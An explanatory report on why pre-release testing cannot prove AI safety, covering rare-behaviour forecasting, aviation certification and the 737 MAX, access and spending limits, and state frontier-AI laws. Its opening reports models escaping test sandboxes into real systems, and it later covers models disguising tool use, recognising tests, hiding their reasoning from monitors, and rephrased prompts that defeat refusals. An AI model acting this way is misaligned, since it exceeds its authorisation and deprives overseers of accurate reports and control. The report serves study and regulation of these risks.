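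In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the internet for a simulation. By September, it had changed its view. Researchers had edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning, in which they explain away evidence that should make them stop, and their recklessness in pursuing a task.

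Anthropic's testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had, however, reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, so it mainly failed to predict how severe they would be. Once it knew what to look for, it built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic is unsure how realistic the simulation is.

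These incidents could have been prevented without anyone predicting them. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and somebody could have checked the connection. But isolation can't help when testers choose to give a model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

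Anthropic also found the incidents late. It began searching in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the fourth incident. Neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Developers' models may therefore have behaved in other unexpected ways that nobody has discovered.

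Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. They report that testing has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The gap is wide for some behaviors and narrow for others, and developers have begun to measure it.

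### How far forecasts reach

Average performance is the easiest thing to forecast. A language model's average error in predicting the next word falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more data and computing power, so they can use small training runs to predict the error of a large one. Such forecasts are of limited use to a regulator, who cares about particular abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe these abilities as "jagged", because leading models do well at some difficult tasks and fail at some that seem simpler.

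Rare behaviors are harder, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate some of them from small samples. An ordinary test records only whether a model gave a harmful answer. They measured how likely each query was to produce one, even if it never did so in the test. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and these rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

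−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c·log n + d,

where c and d are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's probability of a harmful answer by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by another third gives about −2.7, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have roughly a 1 in 460 chance. The worst of 100,000 should have about a 1 in 60 chance, even though the model looked safe in the test.

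Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as seeking power. They made forecasts for use up to about a thousand times larger than the test. For the riskiest request, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, and about a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. For most of the work on dangerous substances, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of full answers would have taken too much computation. They also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of question after release, though attackers have good reason to ask different ones.

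Angell and colleagues have since developed a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the model would need. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect samples from this unsafe version, and then weight each sample by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

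Their results also show that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. The likeliest answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request also made a large difference. A question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, another small model, but the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases had a 19% chance. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to fairly small models that do not reason at length before answering.

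Developers can also forecast behavior from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an existing model, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count how often the new replies contain any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about using a tool. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the rates. It did this with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

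In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it might be 15 or about 7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had corrected the method after the model's release.

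A regulator should be careful with these figures. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model, and they were useful mainly where something did change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

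The method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and old conversations may not resemble what people will ask of a more capable model. Still, it gives some idea of how often developers are surprised. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and a search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. An agency could also use the method to make a rough independent estimate without seeing private data. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when a public collection of conversations was used instead of OpenAI's own.

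### Sorting the behavior of one system

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to read its email and pay its suppliers. Some of what the agent might do is predictable, and the company can limit some of the rest without predicting it.

| What might happen | How much the company can know | What it can do before relying on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong amount on an ordinary invoice | The rate is predictable | Run it on old invoices with payments switched off |
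| The agent loses a large sum in a day | The loss can be bounded, whatever the cause | Have the bank refuse payments above a daily total |
| The agent sends a confidential document to an outsider | The recipients can be bounded, but not the harm from one message | Allow only approved addresses |
| A stranger hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them | The rate is measurable for known tricks and unknown for new ones | Try known tricks, and have people invent others |
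| The agent cannot finish a task by permitted means and tries something else | Largely unknown | Set impossible tasks in an isolated copy of the system |
| Employees give the agent jobs that nobody planned | Unknown until they use it | Start with a few employees and record what they ask for |

If the agent gets 20 of 5,000 old invoices wrong, the company can expect about eight errors in a month with 2,000 invoices, as long as the new invoices resemble the old ones. A daily payment limit of $5,000 caps the direct loss for each day that a fault goes unnoticed, even if the new invoices are different. Email is harder to limit, because a single message can give away a trade secret or commit the company to a contract.

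Past work is harder to replay with agents than with chatbots because an agent's actions change the environment it works in. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents, it had a second model imitate the tools. An automated judge could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. This is encouraging for predicting how agents will handle tasks such as processing invoices, but it doesn't help predict what they will do when strangers change their emails after learning that an agent is reading them.

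The sorting also has to be repeated when the developer updates the model. The company has to run the old invoices again to find out whether the error rate is still 20 in 5,000, though the bank's limit works as it did before.

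## How much testing before release can prove

Suppose the agent that pays suppliers had got none of its 5,000 old invoices wrong. The company still could not conclude that the agent never makes mistakes, because an agent that gets one invoice in 10,000 wrong would pass the same test about 60% of the time. Statisticians have a simple rule for which error rates a clean result excludes, and it helps a regulator judge how much evidence she can reasonably demand before a release.

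### The rule of three

Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean result would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which the chance of that luck is below 5%, so the largest p that they cannot rule out satisfies

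(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n·log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If the agent processes 5,000 test invoices without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At 2,000 invoices a month, that could still mean about one wrong payment a month. A single mistake in the test would have raised the bound to about 4.7/5,000, or 0.09%, so a developer who dismisses one failure as a fluke reports a bound that is about a third too low.

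The table applies the rule to a product that people use a billion times a day, roughly the scale of a popular chatbot.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A product can pass three million trials without a failure and still fail a thousand times a day once it is widely used. That is a serious problem if a failure is a working recipe for a poison rather than a clumsy sentence.

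### What aircraft and cars would need

Aviation regulators, who faced this problem long before AI developers did, require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the combined service life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, shows how to turn this requirement into a failure rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has a hundred parts or functions whose failure could destroy it, the requirement allows each of these to fail at most about once in a billion hours.

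In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test software to show that its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight is only one in a billion. A system that reliable runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, or about 1.14 million years. If 10,000 units ran side by side, the first failure would come after about 114 years on average. By the rule of three, the units would have to run three times as long without a failure to demonstrate the required rate with 95% confidence.

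Fixing bugs as they appear shortens testing, but not nearly enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time from several programs. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

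Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing first finds the faults that cause the most frequent failures, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the program for a long time again.

They also give a formula for someone who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. Anyone who is confident that it will last a million hours must be relying on something other than the test.

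Having separate teams write several versions of the same program did less to get around the limit than engineers had hoped. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 uses, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion uses. But experiments showed that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. A similar problem is likely when a developer uses one AI model to check another, particularly if both learned from much the same text.

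Rushby describes the alternative of adding a very simple program to monitor the complicated one and step in when it does something dangerous. A simple enough monitor may contain no faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 uses, a rate that engineers can measure, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor contains a fault, the two together fail at most once in ten million uses. Multiplying these two numbers is valid, even though multiplying the failure rates of two similar programs is not. The second number is the weak point because experts have to judge it from how the monitor was designed and checked.

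The safety target for cars is much less strict than for aircraft, but road testing is still an impractical way to prove that cars meet it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to be driven. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

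### Regulating without proof

Governments regulated aircraft software and allowed its use without proof that it was as reliable as they required. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) summarise the aviation guidelines of the time as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this summary a caricature. In practice, certification relied heavily on how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software. Other industries faced the same problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommend statistical testing for the most critical software but recognise that it can hardly demonstrate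 ultra-high reliability.

The lack of proof from tests is therefore a good argument against a law that treats passing a test as enough, but a weak reason not to regulate AI. Littlewood and Strigini are dissatisfied with the aviation compromise because good practice does not guarantee a reliable product, and engineers have collected little evidence of how much each practice helps. They would prefer regulators to admit the uncertainty. A regulator can refuse to allow a system, allow it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding target for its first years and defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

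AI developers can copy their product almost for free, which gives them an advantage over aircraft engineers. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten test units. An AI company could run 10,000 copies of a model and get through three million eight-hour tasks in 100 days. It would then need a way to tell whether each task had gone well. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same problem when computers became cheaper: once testers could run enough trials, the main doubts were whether the simulated environment and the program that marked the answers were right.

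Large AI tests usually need another AI model to grade the results. If the grading model detects only half of the failures, a clean result supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 tasks, a test of three million tasks will leave people with about 3,000 false alarms to check. It may be worst at detecting failures that nobody thought to describe to it.

### Does a test need a theory?

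Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that more trials cannot solve the problem, because nobody has a causal theory of deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. Engineers have such a theory for car crashes, which explains how speed and construction affect the outcome. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can therefore expect it to do so at lower speeds too. Without a comparable theory for deep learning, testers can infer little from a good score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, about questions outside the set.

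One reason is that a model can do well on a benchmark without learning the task. Suppose that every dangerous request in a benchmark contains the word "bomb" or "poison" and no harmless request does. A model that refuses whenever it finds one of these words gets a perfect score, but it will also refuse to discuss bath bombs and will explain how to make nerve gas. A tester who sees only the score would miss this problem, though it would be obvious to anyone who understood how the model decides.

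Stanovsky and colleagues tested how fragile such scores are. They took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and wrote each in 20 ways that differed only in details such as capital letters, punctuation and the introductory sentence. They gave every version to 11 fairly small language models and used another model to judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the share of safe answers varied by at least 5% between the best and worst formats, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20%. In some cases, a trivial change turned a refusal into advice on suicide or drug smuggling.

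The experiment is good evidence against certifying a model on one version of each question, but weaker evidence against testing in general, because the researchers also showed how to account for differences between formats. A tester who picks the format at random for each trial can estimate how often the model fails across all such formats, without knowing why some formats cause more failures.

Medicine works this way more often than the argument implies. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still do not fully agree on how it works. The evidence comes from trials that assigned the drug at random, so a difference between the groups was probably due to the drug. Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate a comparison with drugs and accept that approved drugs still cause unexpected harm. They reply that scientists can then correct their causal theory,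 whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. That is a real difference in how people learn from accidents, but it does not explain why a trial of a poorly understood drug is informative.

A drug trial is informative because the patients in it resemble the patients who will take the drug later. Doctors still rely on some theory, since biology gives them reason to expect that next year's patients will react much like this year's. The trial proves little outside the group that the researchers sampled, as the mouse tests of thalidomide showed. Random sampling can therefore substitute for a theory as long as future cases resemble the tested ones, and the objection to AI testing is strongest where they do not.

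### Where AI breaks random sampling

A test result may no longer hold once people change what they use a model for. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 3,000 typical requests, 30 of them medical questions, and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 0.1%. But with so few medical questions in the test, the chatbot could be getting nearly one in ten of them wrong. If medical questions later grow to half of all requests, the overall failure rate could be almost 5%, about fifty times the original bound, without any change to the model. OpenAI saw a shift of this kind when users began to ask ChatGPT for personal advice. Testers can guard against this by testing each important use separately, but only for the uses they anticipate.

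Attackers search for requests that make a model fail, so its average failure rate is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. If a model fails on one random request in a million, someone who uses a program to send it a million random requests has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. They can then reuse the request that worked or publish it. Drugs do not have this problem, because patients do not normally search for the dose and diet that will make a drug hurt them.

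Updates are also a problem, because every new version of a model needs a new test, whereas the chemical in a pill stays the same for decades. Developers can automate the tests, which makes this problem more manageable than the other two.

Repeating the tests can make a pass weaker evidence that a model is good enough. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of a model, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the developer could release that one with a certificate of 95% confidence. The same thing happens less deliberately when engineers keep adjusting a model until its score is good enough. Stanovsky and colleagues report that this has undermined even benchmarks whose questions were hidden. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, add that when developers use benchmarks in training, the model adapts to the test automatically,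 without anyone having to work out how to beat it.

A regulator can reduce this problem by having someone other than the developer keep the test questions, replacing the questions after each use, and requiring the developer to report every attempt at the test. These measures do not address models that recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is part of the evaluation gap.

### A certificate with a number on it

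Perl, who worked on *Beyond Benchmarks*, has since helped design a test that he thinks regulators could use. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but don't define an acceptable failure rate or how to measure it. They propose a two-stage certificate.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the failure rate it will tolerate, δ, and the range of conditions the certificate will cover, ε. For a car's automatic brake, the range might include glare, a scratched lens and a certain amount of sensor noise. The authority can divide the tolerated risk among these conditions according to how often drivers meet them. Levy and Perl compare the decision to setting a speed limit, in which society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. Engineers cannot derive the tolerable failure rate, so someone with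 political authority has to choose it publicly.

In the second stage, the developer or an independent tester measures the system without looking inside it:

1. The tester picks a random set of inputs that the system handles correctly, such as photographs in which it recognises a pedestrian.
2. She makes many slightly altered copies of each photograph, within the range ε, and records how much confidence the system places in its most plausible wrong answer.
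3. She checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and if necessary rescales them so that they do.
4. From the curve, she calculates how often the wrong answer would win.
5. She averages the results over all the photographs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no more than δ.

The estimated failure rate depends mostly on the assumption that the car's confidence scores follow a bell curve. Suppose its confidence in "no pedestrian" averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the car fails to brake when that confidence exceeds 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a value from a normal distribution exceeds it about once in a billion times. A tester could reach this figure with 1,000 altered photographs without seeing a failure. But 1,000 photographs can confirm the shape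 of the curve only near its middle. She has no data at the far end, where the failures occur, and a small departure from the bell curve there could make the true rate thousands of times higher.

The checks that Levy and Perl cite do not remove this doubt. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method came within 1% of the exact answer, in under 16 minutes instead of hours. For a language model given text with typing errors, the scores often did not fit a bell curve, which voids the formal guarantee. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% correct when the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. But those failure rates are about 6%, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method estimates a rate of one in a billion.

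The margin in the last step causes a different difficulty. It comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the results vary from one photograph to another. If α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong and m is the number of photographs,

margin = √(log(1/α) / 2m).

With α at 1%, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 photographs, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires 2.3 million. For their worked example of a braking system, Levy and Perl adopt the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. Even if the target were one failure in a billion photographs, the formula would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ of them, which would take some 73,000 years at a million a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative and that a safe system could be denied a certificate because of it. They report no measurements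 from the braking system.

The certificate leaves out much of what makes AI hard to test. It does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε, and any significant update requires a new one. Random alterations can also miss a small group of inputs on which the system fails badly. These restrictions may be acceptable for a narrow system with a tolerated failure rate of perhaps one in a hundred. A car, for example, could hand control back to the driver when it detects conditions outside the certificate. For a general-purpose model, nobody can say what ε should be, and a list of typing errors and rephrasings covers very little of what a billion people might ask.

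Even so, the first stage would improve many laws. Stanovsky and colleagues instead propose keeping a human in charge of every dangerous use of AI, whatever its test results, and putting warning labels on the rest. Levy and Perl object that people who supervise fast automated systems tend to trust them too much. With a published failure rate, outsiders can at least check the figure and refute it if it is wrong.

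### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network's internal workings produce its behavior. If they fully succeeded, they would provide the causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing, and regulators could draw conclusions about untested cases. Mathematicians can already do something similar for very small networks by proving that no input within a given range produces a dangerous output. But Levy and Perl report that such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

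The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is looking for a method between proof and sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes the aim as estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically from its weights alone, even if testers have never seen it do so. His rule is never to assume that untested behavior resembles tested behavior, an assumption the rule of three depends on. The center has a method that beats sampling for a simple type of network with random weights and random inputs. It still has to extend this method to trained models and to the questions real users ask, and someone would have to define "catastrophe" mathematically.

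Interpretability teams at two of the largest AI companies have become less ambitious. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding neural networks. The team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior as it happens and finding its cause. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

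Part of the reason for the change at Anthropic is that models' written reasoning, an easier source of evidence, is becoming less useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so testers who rely on written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors that use tools to translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

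For now, interpretability can more easily give a regulator reasons for doubt than reasons for confidence. If researchers find signs inside a model that it recognised a safety test, the regulator should discount its good score and ask for a more realistic test. If they find none, they may have missed them, and the regulator still doesn't know how the model will behave in untested cases.

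## Writing design standards that do not rely on a forecast

A regulator who does not know how a model will behave in untested cases can still ask how much damage it could do if it behaved as badly as possible. The answer depends on which accounts, machines and people the model can reach, and engineers can restrict that access without understanding how the model works.

A list of forbidden outputs depends on a forecast, and so does a required score on a fixed benchmark, because each covers only the failures that someone thought of in advance. For an AI model that runs a laboratory, a design standard could instead require a chemist to approve each order before the supplier ships any chemicals. This restricts what the model can make even if nobody has guessed what it might try, although it relies on the chemist's judgment.

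### Limits that hold whatever the system does

Companies have long placed limits like this on employees and machines, and most of them carry over to AI.

| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | The agent can read the calendar but not the payroll | Somebody grants wider access for convenience, or the agent finds a password |
| Spending and speed limits | The agent can delete at most ten files an hour, so people have time to notice | One action does all the damage |
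| Physical or network separation | A model under test runs on computers with no internet connection | Somebody leaves a connection open, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises |
| Independent backups | The company can restore any record that the agent deletes | The agent's login also opens the backup |
| Human approval of irreversible acts | A contract goes out only after a manager agrees | The manager approves everything |
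| A tested shutdown | Staff can cut the agent off within a minute, and practice doing so | Nobody has tried it lately, or other systems have come to depend on the agent |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why these limits matter more for agents than for older software. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and can change them along the way. A policy of reviewing the agent's decisions is therefore not enough, and the company has to use technical means to stop the agent from going beyond what the company expects. A written instruction does not count, because the agent may misunderstand or ignore it. Reed and colleagues also warn that training may reward agents for getting around monitoring and safeguards. The limit should therefore depend on something the agent cannot change, such as an unplugged network cable or a bank's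 computer.

Limits of this kind also suit the way companies buy AI. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not what each customer will use it for, and that the customer, who does know the use, is often unaware of the weaknesses. The customer can still restrict an agent's access, because that requires knowing only what she has connected it to.

### The largest loss a payments agent can cause

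Take the agent that pays a company's suppliers. Suppose that it handles about 100 small invoices a day, worth $4,000 in all, and that the bank rejects any payment above $500. This cap alone does not limit the daily loss, because the agent could make 1,000 payments of $500 and spend half a million dollars. The company also needs a limit on the number of payments or on their total. If c is the largest payment the bank will accept, n the number of payments it will accept in a day, and T the daily total, then the most that can leave the account in a day is

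L = min(n × c, T).

With c at $500, n at 150 and T at $5,000, L is the smaller of $75,000 and $5,000, so the company can lose at most $5,000 a day. That limit holds whether the agent misreads an invoice, obeys a fraudster or sets out to steal, so nobody has to estimate how likely any of these is.

A $5,000 daily spending limit on an AI agent still depends on assumptions about the systems around the agent. The bank has to enforce the limit, and the agent must have no way to raise it, borrow money or pay by another route. If ten copies of the agent each have their own account, together they can spend $50,000 a day. A fault that begins on Friday and goes unnoticed until Monday can cost $20,000, because the agent can spend up to the limit on each of the four days. If the limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. The bank can prevent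 this by applying the limit to any 24-hour period instead of to each calendar day.

The formula also covers only money the agent pays out. If the agent forgets to pay the fire insurance, the loss could be much larger. For some harms, no similar calculation is possible. Limiting the number of answers a chatbot gives is little help if one answer could enable someone to make a biological weapon.

This protection makes the agent less convenient to use. If 2% of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices exceed $500, someone has to approve 40 payments a month, which takes less than seven hours at ten minutes each. A cap of $20 might send most invoices to a person and make the agent pointless. Approved payments also fall outside the $5,000 limit, so a clerk who approves whatever the agent proposes can empty the account. The company therefore has a reason to request approval rarely enough that the clerk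 still reads the invoices.

### How regulators certify aircraft software

Aviation authorities combine limits on what one failure can do with evidence about how engineers wrote the software. Under the ARP 4754 guideline, engineers list an aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and set a tolerable failure rate for each. Levy and Perl describe a rate of one failure in a billion hours for a critical function such as flight control. Regulators accept less dangerous failures more often, about once in ten million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in 100,000 hours for a "major" one, which adds to the crew's work and reduces safety margins.

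Because no practical test could show that software meets the strictest target, a separate standard, DO-178, requires evidence about the engineers' work. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The current version sets 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D. Engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link all code back to a requirement. If a Level A program makes a decision based on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. For many objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

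Certification also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers can follow this rule without predicting which part will fail, and it is the reason critical systems have spare sensors and computers.

Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This is an impressive record for a method that never measures the failure rate it is supposed to guarantee, though the record depends on what counts as a software failure.

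### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which tended to raise the aircraft's nose in some steep maneuvers. To correct this, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, another bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

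The program did what its specification required, but the assumptions behind the specification were wrong. Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight and correct it within about four seconds, so it classified such an activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That classification allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots in the tests therefore did not face the several alarms that such a fault sets off and that the pilots of both flights had to deal with.

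The danger was predictable, because a more realistic simulation could have revealed it. Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, according to a 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee.

A process standard can show that engineers built what the specification describes, but not that the specification is safe. This is why the crashes do not undermine the record that Levy and Perl cite. Somebody still has to question the assumptions about what will fail and how people will react, preferably somebody who does not gain from a lenient answer.

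In this case, much of that job fell to Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. This is sensible because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency could not easily hire enough people to replace them. But during development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training crews would need. The agency had the power to refuse approval, as Kelsey had with thalidomide, but it lacked the facts that would have given it a reason to.

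Boeing's repair relied mostly on limits. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the controls. This last limit protects the aircraft even if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

AI developers cannot adopt DO-178 as it stands, because no engineer can link an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. Levy and Perl describe a European working group that is looking for another way to certify neural networks in aircraft. Developers can already borrow the rule about single failures by treating the model as a part that may fail at any moment and designing the rest of the system so that a failure of the model is not catastrophic.

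### Rules about how a company manages risk

Coglianese and Crum would leave most of the details to companies through management-based rules, under which each company writes its own plan for controlling risks. A company can then respond to a hazard it discovered last week without waiting for the legislature to change a fixed rule. Coglianese and Crum compare this approach to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as someone keeps hold of the other end. They prefer it to the popular idea of "guardrails" for AI because guardrails protect drivers along a known road, and AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for lawmakers to mark out its road in advance.

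There is some evidence from other industries that such rules work. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, found that American factories cut their toxic releases more in states that required them to plan how to pollute less. But the effect seemed to fade after about six years, and a factory can measure its pollution more easily than an AI company can measure the risk of a catastrophe.

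Three American states now regulate frontier models largely in this way. California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and, according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*, amended it in March 2026 to match California's law closely. Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

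The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. Among other things, the company has to describe:

- how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, and what safeguards it then applies
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
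- how it protects the weights from theft
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company.

The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It may change its framework, but it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The other two states allow up to $3 million for repeated violations.

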